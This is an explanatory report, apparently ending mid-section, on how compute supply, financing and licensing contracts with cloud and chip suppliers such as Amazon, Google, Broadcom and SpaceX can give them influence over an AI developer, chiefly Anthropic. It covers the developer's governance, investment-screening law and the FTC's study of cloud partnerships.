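# Outside Control of AI Developers Through Compute, Cloud and Licensing Contracts

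## How AI developers pay for compute, and what counts as control

An AI developer is a company that trains large general-purpose AI models, such as the well-known OpenAI and Anthropic. Training takes compute, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Developers commonly rent compute from other companies, and the bills can exceed what they could pay from sales. So they also pay by issuing shares or notes to the supplier, promising it years of future spending, or licensing their models to it.

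Such contracts can give a supplier or an investor influence over the developer beyond what its shareholding provides. This raises the legal question of whether governments can review the deal on national security grounds, chiefly through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) or under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021. It also raises the practical question of whether the terms let an outsider influence how the developer builds its models, when it releases them and how it makes them safe. The answers can differ for the same deal. In most well-documented cases both parties are American, so CFIUS has no foreign investor to review, however much influence the terms give over the developer's decisions.

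### Why developers depend on a few suppliers

Developers train and run advanced models in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can build at that scale. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what compute suppliers could do for AI regulation, explains that the upfront cost leads many developers to rent compute instead of building. The largest American companies that rent it out, called cloud providers, are Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

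Anthropic's accounts give the clearest picture of the sums, because the company had to publish many of its contracts before it went public in November 2026. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later those costs had fallen to 55 percent of revenue, or about $9 billion of $16.3 billion for the half-year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments for later years at $895.4 billion. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17.0 billion.

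Not every announced commitment is a fixed debt. Zinner points out that some of Anthropic's contracts set minimum payments, while others allow either side to cancel or depend on capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver. Even so, selling stock could not cover a total this large. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it was selling 956 million new shares at $83.00 each, which comes to about $79 billion before fees, or less than a tenth of the commitments.

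The rest has to come from customers, lenders and the suppliers themselves, so one company can end up in several roles. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it and buy its models for their own use or products. Each also develops its own AI models, according to a January 2025 study by the FTC, the US competition and consumer protection agency. Some suppliers also lend. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, according to filed contracts described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

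A supplier can also support a deal without providing the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion that outside investors committed to lend to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic's use. Broadcom promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying, which lowered the interest rate. Broadcom gains from every system using these chips that goes into service, so it had a commercial reason to take the risk.

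### A compute-for-equity deal, step by step

In a compute-for-equity deal, a supplier gives the developer money in return for shares or convertible debt, and the developer spends much of that money on the supplier's compute. An invented example with round numbers shows how the money moves.

1. A cloud provider pays a developer $10 billion. It takes $4 billion of that in non-voting shares and lends the other $6 billion on notes that will turn into shares at the next funding round.
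2. The developer signs a cloud contract with the same provider. It must spend at least $10 billion over five years, whether or not it uses the capacity.
3. The developer pays $2 billion a year, and the provider reports the payments as cloud revenue.
4. The notes convert. After five years the original $10 billion is back with the provider, which still holds its shares and has a customer whose software runs on its chips.

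The provider's stake still costs it money, even though it takes in as much cloud revenue as it invests. Suppose it costs the provider 60 cents to supply a dollar's worth of cloud services. Over the five years, it pays $10 billion for the stake and $6 billion to run the service, and it takes in $10 billion, so it is $6 billion out of pocket. But if compute is scarce, the provider could have sold the same capacity to another customer at the same price, so the stake effectively costs it $10 billion. The deal is a bargain for the provider mainly when the capacity would otherwise have stood idle.

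Amazon's dealings with Anthropic follow this pattern on a larger scale. Amazon invested around $8 billion in instalments from 2023. In its April 2026 accounts, the holding was worth about $74 billion on paper, including $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Amazon bought about $5 billion more in shares that spring and agreed to provide up to another $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and, with some exceptions, make up any shortfall.

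Critics call this circular financing. Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, argues that a substantial portion of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, comes directly or indirectly from those two companies. Amazon's direct investment of $13 billion so far is less than an eighth of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it, and the further $15 billion would raise that share to about a quarter. Most of the money must therefore come from elsewhere. Baker's argument seems to depend more on the indirect route, in which backing from two very large companies made other investors more willing to invest.

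### The instruments

A company can issue shares that carry a claim on its value but no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Class N holders are mainly what the company calls "strategic business partners".

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on stated conditions. Until it converts, its holder is a lender, and a list of shareholders understates the holder's interest. Amazon still has $6.2 billion of older notes that did not convert, because conversion would have taken its stake above a 12 percent cap. Amazon can waive that cap by itself, so the cap offers the developer little protection. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives a projected post-offering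 stake for Amazon that is higher than 12 percent, without a public explanation of the gap.

The other common instruments are promises about access, approval or treatment. The examples here are invented.

| Term | What its holder gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A director who votes on the board's decisions | A cloud provider chooses one of nine directors, who votes on the annual budget |
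| Board observer | A person who attends board meetings and sees board papers but has no vote | The provider's head of strategy listens while the board debates whether to delay a model |
| Information right | Financial or technical information that is not public | Every quarter the developer sends the provider its forecast of chip demand |
| Consent right | A veto over a listed kind of decision | The developer needs an investor's written approval before it can sell itself |
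| Exclusivity clause | A promise to use one partner only, for a stated purpose or time | For three years the developer trains its models only in the provider's data centres |
| Parity clause | A promise that the partner's platform gets models, features or terms as good and as early as the developer's own | On the day a model appears in the developer's own app, the provider's customers get it too |

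A contract term's label is a poor guide to how much control the term gives outsiders. The observer in the table cannot vote on the delay, but learns of it when the directors do and can call the chief executive that evening. The same-day promise in the parity clause could prevent a developer from trying a risky model on a small group of its own users first, even though the clause looks purely commercial.

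### Three meanings of control

People who disagree about whether a supplier controls a developer are often using the word in different senses.

In the narrowest sense, control means the legal power to win a shareholder vote or appoint most of the board. By this definition, Anthropic's suppliers do not control it. Amazon and Google, with a projected 28.4 percent of the stock between them, generally have no votes. A company owned by the founders holds a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's shares carry any claim on Anthropic's value.

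Control can also mean a specific right over one decision. A lender that owns no shares may still be able to veto a merger, and a partner with an exclusivity clause determines where the developer trains its models until the clause expires. Such a right is narrow but can be absolute within its scope. A majority shareholder who wants the merger cannot outvote the lender, so someone has to persuade the lender or pay it off. This kind of control depends on which decisions the contract lists, not on the size of the holder's stake.

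The loosest sense of control is the leverage a supplier has when a developer depends on it, which requires no control right. Heim and colleagues observed that compute providers can restrict a customer's access, and proposed that regulators use this against companies that break the rules. A provider could also restrict access for its own reasons. For example, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, another of its suppliers, cover capacity that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI canceled, Anthropic would have three months to replace capacity that costs more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

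It is much harder to establish whether a supplier could use such a position to influence a particular decision. Suppliers also depend on developers. SpaceXAI would lose the same $3.1 billion a month, and a supplier like Amazon would reduce the value of its own holding if it withheld chips from the developer. A threat to cut off supply is most believable when the supplier has other buyers waiting and the developer has no alternative supplier. Influence may also leave little written evidence, since a developer may drop a plan because it expects a supplier to object. Minimum payments, notice periods and funding conditions in a contract can show that one side depends on the other, but other evidence is needed to show that anyone exploited that dependence.

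### What investment screening and merger control are for

Two branches of law, investment screening and merger control, deal with outside stakes in companies. In investment screening, officials ask whether an investment creates a national security risk, so they consider who the investor is and what the deal would let it see or decide. Foreign state investors, such as the sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi that back Anthropic, are an obvious subject for such a review. In merger control, officials ask whether an acquisition harms competition. The FTC raised this kind of concern when it asked whether cloud partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers. CFIUS, the UK government and the competition authorities define control differently, so the same contract can count as control under one definition but not another.

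Legislators did not write foreign investment law or competition law to settle who decides on AI safety. Suppose an American cloud provider obtains the right to approve the release date of every model an American developer makes. CFIUS would have no foreign investor to examine. A competition authority might worry that the provider would hold back a product that rivals its own. But if the provider pressed for earlier releases and the developer cut its safety testing short to comply, customers would get the product sooner, and the authority might see no harm to competition. Safety can come up indirectly in these reviews, for instance when a foreign investor would gain access to a dangerous model. Still, clearance under both branches of law is weak evidence that an outsider has no influence on safety decisions.

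Assessing such a deal starts with the documents, because press accounts of stakes and commitments often differ, though companies may black out prices and targets even in the contracts they file. The next step is to go through the votes and board rights, the supply and financing conditions, and the model licence and technical access, and work out what each lets its holder do. This has to come before the legal tests, which depend more on particular rights than on the headline price. The legal tests leave open which decisions about building, releasing and safeguarding models those rights extend to, so that is the last thing to determine.

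## Finding the contracts and reading votes, board seats and consultation rights

A private AI developer rarely has to publish its contracts, so the public usually learns of a deal from a press release with a headline sum. The detailed terms come out when one of the companies sells shares to the public, when a regulator explains a decision, when a contract becomes evidence in a lawsuit, or when an agency orders companies to hand over documents and then reports on them. All of these sources have gaps, so checking more than one is worthwhile.

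### Where the terms appear

The fullest source is usually Form S-1, the registration statement a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the US public. The company attaches its main contracts as numbered exhibits. On 7 October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) had to guess at parts of how Anthropic was run in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, because the investors' rights agreement and the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust were secret. Anthropic filed both on 26 October, among 33 exhibits that Rijo sorted by number.

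| Exhibits | Contents | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 3.5 | Charter and bylaws | Which shares vote, and who elects the directors |
| 4.1 to 4.7 | Investors' rights agreement; five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google | Information rights, vetoes, conditions on funding |
| 10.1 to 10.14 | Other material contracts, including a credit agreement, a chip lease, a stockholders' agreement and two voting proxies | What a lender can forbid, and who votes shares that someone else owns |
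| 99.1 and 99.2 | Trust and founder agreements | Who chooses the trustees, and who can end the arrangement |

Rijo's list contains no general cloud contract and no agreement for selling Anthropic's models through the cloud providers' marketplaces. A parity clause would normally be in one of those contracts, so a reader who finds none in the October exhibits can't conclude that none exists. Marketplace sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

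Lawsuits can expose a deal even when the developer is not a party. An anonymous web page, *anthropic follow the money*, traces the first confirmation of Google's 14 percent stake in Anthropic to filings in Google's antitrust trial. It also reports that Google could own at most 15 percent and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. The page is a weak source, and anyone relying on those details should find the court filing. Regulators' published decisions are more dependable because officials must set out the facts behind their reasoning, as the UK competition authority did for Microsoft and OpenAI.

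Standard forms help a reader notice what is unusual in a contract. The US National Venture Capital Association's model investors' rights agreement (NVCA, 2025) uses the term "DPA Triggering Rights" for rights that can bring an investment before CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the US. The DPA is the Defense Production Act, which gives the committee its powers. The definition covers control, access to non-public technical information, and a seat or observer on the board. Searching a long exhibit for that phrase, and for "observer", "consult" and "prior written consent", is a quick way to find the relevant passages.

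### Reading around the redactions

Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, lets a company omit information from a contract it files if the information is not material and the company treats it as private or confidential. The mark "[***]" shows where information has been omitted. The same mark appears in the drug company Alumis' *Amended and Restated Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2024), so the practice extends to agreements about shareholders' rights as well as supply contracts.

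The omissions Rijo lists in Anthropic's exhibits are all numbers: the price of a group of chips, the revenue targets behind Google's funding, the units of capacity behind Amazon's, and several prices at which notes convert into shares. The words around a missing number usually remain, and they can answer most questions about control. For example, if a clause lets a provider stop paying when the developer's quarterly revenue falls below a redacted sum, the reader still learns who holds the right, what triggers it and what its holder may then do. But the reader can't tell how close the developer is to the trigger, and therefore whether the right is a remote precaution or a constant pressure.

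When an exhibit partly hides a term, other documents can sometimes fill in the details. The prospectus, the part of the filing written for investors, may describe the term, and a listed supplier may report the same deal in its own accounts. Comparing successive drafts can also help, because later ones may include details missing from earlier ones. Anthropic's October filing left the price and the number of shares blank. By 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a range of $70 to $78 a share, and the final price was $83.

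In securities law, information is "material" if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A supplier's right to see the results of safety tests might matter a great deal to someone studying AI risk but have little effect on the share price, so a company could in principle treat it as immaterial. Nothing in Rijo's list suggests that Anthropic did this, but a reader can't rule it out from a redacted exhibit.

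### What the FTC found in three partnerships

The best evidence on consultation rights comes from documents that the companies did not choose to publish. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study. FTC staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which draws on company documents up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

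The orders are a good checklist for anyone with the power to request documents. They required every agreement, including schedules and side letters, and evidence of each company's influence over its partner's product launches, pricing, staffing and decisions about who gets access. They also covered board seats and other oversight rights, including rights a company held but had not used.

The study covers three partnerships. The sums below come from public reports, not from the confidential documents.

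| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported cloud spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised to spend more with Google than Google had reportedly invested. Staff found from internal documents that several companies appeared to see the investment and the spending commitment as linked, although at least one company claimed publicly that the two were separate and negotiated by different teams. One cloud provider listed the large spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for the deal. Another reasoned that it risked little, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money.

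**Consultation and notice.** At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer. One gave the provider input on a subject that the published version blacks out, and at least one gave it advance notice of important decisions. The redaction makes the right to give input hard to assess, since input on a marketing plan is very different from input on a model's release date. Staff thought these rights could give providers influence, but found that companies had used them to varying degrees and that their potential effect on daily operations varied. A right to be consulted doesn't oblige the developer to follow the advice, but advance notice can give the provider time to object before a decision is final.

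One provider said it had sought parity with its developer's own platform. Its "core ask" was to get new models and updates at the same time, and it also wanted equal features, support, pricing, marketing and regional availability. The staff read the terms of at least one partnership as preventing the developer from releasing a new model by itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for customers who bought from it directly.

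This is the clearest case in the study of a commercial term affecting a release decision. The developer has to delay a release if the partner's cloud is not ready, but the restriction does not by itself force an early release, so it could improve or reduce safety. The public version omits the clause, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made exceptions for small trials or safety testing.

**Information.** At least one provider saw its partner developer's customer count and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that AI would need. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one provider planned to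 train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models.

The staff hid which company did what, but readers can work out a little of it. Two of the three partnerships involve Anthropic, so any statement about "multiple" partnerships must include at least one of Anthropic's. Staff used that word for provisions restricting how developers could share benefits with other cloud companies, and for access to core technology such as models, training methods and source code. Each kind of term therefore appeared in at least one Anthropic partnership in 2024. Staff attributed the strict parity term only to "at least one" partnership, which could be any of the three.

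### How far the study can be trusted

The FTC staff caution that the study reflects their own views, not necessarily the Commission's, and should not be taken to describe partnerships other than the three it covers. They also say that it is not a formal legal or economic analysis and doesn't assess whether anyone broke the law. The study relies heavily on internal documents, which are better evidence of what a company wanted than of what it got. For example, a provider that wrote "we've sought parity" may not have won it on every point.

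Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson accepted only part of the report. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), which Ferguson joined, dissents from the fifth section, where staff discuss how the partnerships might affect access to chips and talent, the cost of switching suppliers, and the use of sensitive information. Holyoak still thought the study gave a more detailed understanding of the partnerships than had been available, and that it left "no doubt" about the significant roles that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI products and markets. The findings on consultation, parity and information are in the fourth section, so her dissent seems to leave them largely intact.

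Holyoak also suggested that future work might examine a question the staff had not pursued, whether contracts between such companies contain terms or design requirements that change consumer products in ways that restrict speech. Her concern was censorship, but a design requirement could also weaken or strengthen a model's safeguards. The study doesn't report whether the contracts contained any such requirements.

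The study's largest limit is now its age, because the companies have since rewritten the deals. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, a small fraction of its current minimum. In a May funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed new compute agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, and with SpaceX. It still called Amazon's cloud business its primary cloud provider and training partner, but its models were by then also on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Microsoft and OpenAI have also renegotiated their partnership. The study is still a useful record of what cloud providers ask for when they have leverage, but it can't establish what any current contract contains.

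### Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI

Microsoft had no representative on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. It offered to hire Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back under a largely new board. At the end of the month, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a board observer.

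Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. Press reports cited by the FTC linked the decision to antitrust scrutiny. According to the FTC, a company spokesperson said that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, and that there would be regular stakeholder meetings to share progress and "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".

When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, it lost the chance to hear the directors disagree, because at a stakeholder meeting the developer chooses what to present. But the seat was never the main source of Microsoft's influence. That influence was probably most visible during the November 2023 crisis, when Microsoft had no seat. It could put pressure on OpenAI because it supplied the compute, could employ the staff and had licence rights that, its chief executive said, would let it continue the work without OpenAI. Judging the relationship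 by board seats would have missed this influence.

The FTC notes that one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. This was the investor Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. A shared director owes duties to both companies and can vote, so comparing the two lists of directors is worthwhile even when the contract gives the supplier no seat.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

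Anthropic's filings show that it has taken much more care to keep its suppliers from voting. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, sets out five classes of stock, and the November amendment describes the same division of powers.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
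| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public shareholders and others | One vote a share, within the remaining 49.9 percent | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Full |

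Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the Trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three. The founders' single share decides the general vote if they agree among themselves, so the Trust and the founders can together fill the entire board. Removing one of the three directors elected by the general vote would ordinarily take the same vote. Filling one of the Trust's four seats also requires an additional approval. This amounts to a veto over the appointment, so it is worth checking the charter to see who gives that approval.

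Outside investors used to have more say. Before the offering, according to loops, holders of voting preferred stock elected one director of their own. Earlier versions of the charter required either that director or 61 percent of the board to approve certain decisions, which were listed in a secret agreement. This consent right was unusual in that the charter gave it to a director, and a reader would need the secret agreement to know what it covered. The three seats outside the Trust's control now go to the general vote, so the preferred holders' separate seat appears to be gone.

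**The Trust.** The filings give suppliers no obvious way to influence the trustees who run the Trust, which controls most of Anthropic's board. The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of management and investors when it announced that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined them. One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus.

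The Trust's power is also narrower than its board majority suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, but do not approve models.

Anthropic can't dilute the founders' Class F vote by issuing more stock. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Class A holders would then decide the general vote, and a large outside shareholder could have more influence than it can today.

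**The employees.** Class E stock has no financial value, and Rijo reports that employees lose it if they go to work for a competitor. It matters as a check on the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the arrangement as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trustees. Suppliers, who hold Class N stock, appear to have no part in that decision.

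The exhibits include proxies that give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes of two charities that own its stock, and the charities cannot revoke them. A list of shareholders therefore doesn't necessarily show who controls the votes. These proxies don't help any supplier, but a similar proxy at another company could give a supplier the votes of a friendly shareholder.

### Suppliers' shares and Amazon's cap

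Suppliers bought more of Anthropic when it went public. In a private sale that closed on 20 November, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners bought about $26.0 billion of its Class N stock (Anthropic, 2026). TSMC Partners, which belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, is the only one of the seven buyers with a foreign parent.

Class N stock generally regains a vote when the partner holding it sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, because it then converts to Class A. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent after the offering. A fund that Anthropic set up for public benefit holds about another 5 percent in Class N, so Class A can be at most about 67 percent of the stock. If Amazon sold its entire stake to one unaffiliated buyer, that buyer would hold at least 18 percent of the enlarged Class A, or about 9 percent of the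 general vote. That would not be enough to win an election against the founders, but it could still interest a screening authority if the buyer were foreign.

Amazon's 12 percent cap kept some of its notes from converting, yet Amazon ended up with a stake well above 12 percent when other notes converted at the offering. The reason is unclear. Amazon may have waived the cap, the cap may apply only to certain notes, or the percentage may be calculated against a larger total that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

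A limit that only the investor can waive probably exists for the investor's benefit, for instance to keep its stake below a threshold in accounting or merger rules. Google's purchase agreement has a comparable limit. EconoTimes reports that if the full purchase had taken Google over a contractual ownership threshold, Google would have received fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note. This kind of cap therefore limits how many shares a supplier owns, but not how much money it has at stake. It helps to check what total the percentage refers to, who can waive the cap, and what happens to any investment above it.

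### What a supplier can still learn or block

An investors' rights agreement usually sets out an investor's rights to receive information, appoint a board observer and take part in later share sales. In venture-backed companies, the information and observer rights commonly end when the company goes public, while rights that help investors sell their stock continue. Rijo lists Anthropic's agreement without describing its terms, so finding out whether any supplier kept special access requires reading the exhibit itself, starting with the termination clause, because some of the rights it grants may have expired on the day of the offering.

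Suppliers can learn a good deal without that agreement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bill Anthropic's customers through their marketplaces, collect the payments and pass on the proceeds after fees, so they can see who buys through them and how much. The FTC found that at least one provider compared how often its cloud customers used its own models and other companies' models, and used the results in business decisions. Suppliers can also use orders for future capacity to estimate how much computing the developer expects to need and when.

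Class N stock carries no vote except where the law requires one, so its holders can block very little as shareholders. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law gives even a non-voting class a vote on charter changes that would adversely alter that class's own rights. Amazon and Google, which together hold about 28 percent of the company, would probably dominate such a vote. They could use it to block, for example, a change that reduced their stock's claim on the company's value, but they could not use it to stop a model release or choose a chief executive.

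The share structure does not stop a supplier from refusing to pay or deliver if the developer misses a contract condition. Even though the founders can win every general vote and the Trust can replace most of the board, Anthropic would still have to meet the condition or find the money elsewhere.

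## Reading the compute supply and financing terms

A supplier without voting rights can still affect a developer's plans if it can stop deliveries, hold back money or call in a debt. Its leverage depends on which company would lose more if the relationship ended. A reader can estimate that from what the developer must pay, which other suppliers it may use, how much notice it would get before a cut-off, and what it must achieve to receive the next funding instalment.

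### Minimum spending

A minimum spending clause requires the developer to pay for an agreed amount of compute, even if it goes unused. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, in addition to the $110 billion it must spend with Amazon. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver capacity, so a late provider can't collect for chips it has not installed.

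Such a clause discourages a developer from switching even if the supplier never threatens it. Suppose a developer must spend $10 billion with one provider and has so far found uses for only $7 billion of compute. The developer can use the other $3 billion of capacity at no extra cost, so a rival provider would have to offer compute for free to match the price.

The payments also continue if the developer slows down. In its November amendment, Rijo reports, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI, which could trigger extra safety rules. If those rules led it to hold back a model, it would still owe the minimum payments, though it could use the capacity to run its existing models for customers.

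Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an issue of a newsletter that analyses the company's filings. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $67.8 billion. Revenue has been growing fast, so the comparison probably overstates the strain, but Anthropic is vulnerable because its customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

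### Exclusivity, first refusal and scarce chips

OpenAI accepted a form of exclusivity early on, when it agreed to run some of its services only on Microsoft's cloud, CNBC reports. A right of first refusal is milder because the developer may seek other offers, though the holder can take the business by matching the best one. A rival provider that expects to be matched has little reason to prepare a serious bid, and the holder learns the size, date and price of the developer's next data centre. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, so any such clause in its contracts must be fairly narrow.

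When chips are scarce, the supplier also decides which customers wait. This matters most when the supplier trains its own models. SpaceX, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and also develops the Grok models. In its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX says it can use its compute for its own AI applications while giving outside customers access to "select compute capacity".

So far SpaceX seems to have favoured paying customers over its own projects. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned engineers they could be fired for wasting chips, because Anthropic and Google were paying billions to rent them, and that he has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. SpaceX could reverse this commercial choice. A contract protects a developer better if it guarantees a quantity by a date, ranks the developer's orders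 against those of the supplier's own teams and sets a penalty for late delivery. If those terms are missing, a supplier could slow down a competitor without breaching the contract.

### Termination and notice in the SpaceX lease

A notice period is the time a developer has to find other compute after its supplier gives notice that it will end the contract. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic show how much this period can differ from a deal's reported length.

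SpaceX disclosed in a May 2026 filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion, or about 36 months at the full rate. SpaceX also disclosed in the filing that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, so neither company had committed to anything close to three years.

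A week later, Musk called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter" in a post on X, quoted in *How long is Anthropic’s lease with SpaceX?* (2026). Read literally, the firm commitment would last about nine months, six months plus three months' notice, and be worth at most $11.25 billion, a quarter of the headline figure.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and quotes SpaceX's final June prospectus, which allowed termination on 90 days' notice after an initial three months. Together those periods come to about 180 days, so Musk's 180 days may already have included the notice. If so, the firm commitment was only about six months and $7.5 billion.

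IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters, put the maximum value of Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX at $84.5 billion in September. By late October, the companies had raised it to $120.5 billion and lengthened the period in which neither side can give notice to end the deal.

| Account of the lease | Full term | Earliest exit | Firm payments |
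|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first public filing, 20 May | About $45 billion | 90 days after notice | At most $3.75 billion |
| Musk's post, 28 May, read literally | Not stated | About nine months from the start | At most $11.25 billion |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | About $45 billion | About six months from the start | At most $7.5 billion |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 26 October | Up to $120.5 billion | Early April 2027 for one agreement, end of May for the other | About $12 billion to $19 billion from December 2026 |

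The last range assumes the full fee of about $3.1 billion a month from December. Both agreements would run at least four more months, which costs $12.4 billion, and one would run two months longer. The exact total depends on how the fee is split between them.

The short notice period suited SpaceX. Musk wrote that it was "our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX cited it in a letter to the SEC to explain why it had not filed the contracts. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX argued that its business did not depend on the contracts because it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence in that letter, but it was still telling a regulator that it could lose Anthropic as a customer without much harm.

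Either Anthropic or SpaceX might end their compute lease next year, though neither can give notice before January. In November, responding to reports that Anthropic could stop renting as early as mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that the opposite might turn out to be true, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

**Musk's "reclaim" statement.** Musk has also said publicly that SpaceX may reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. No published contract is known to contain such a right. SpaceX did not file the agreements, and they do not appear in Rijo's account of Anthropic's exhibits, so outsiders cannot check whether Musk was describing a contract term or only what SpaceX intends to do. He had also promised a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX ended the lease, but it is unclear whether that promise binds SpaceX either.

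If the clause exists, it would matter most before the notice windows open in January and March, because it might let SpaceX withdraw chips that it must otherwise keep supplying. Once the windows open, SpaceX can leave for any reason with 90 days' notice. A right to leave for any reason gives a supplier more leverage than a right to leave over safety, because the supplier doesn't have to show that anything harmful happened.

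An outsider that could cut off a dangerous model might make the developer more careful. But SpaceX would be judging a competitor, under a standard as vague as "harms humanity", while having other uses for the chips. It could cut off only the capacity it supplies, so Anthropic could keep running the same model in Amazon's or Google's data centres.

### Default, cross-default and the Broadcom notes

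A default clause lists the events that let a lender or lessor act early, typically a missed payment, a broken promise or insolvency. That lender or lessor may then be able to stop lending, demand immediate repayment or take back equipment. Under a cross-default clause, a default on one contract counts as a default on another.

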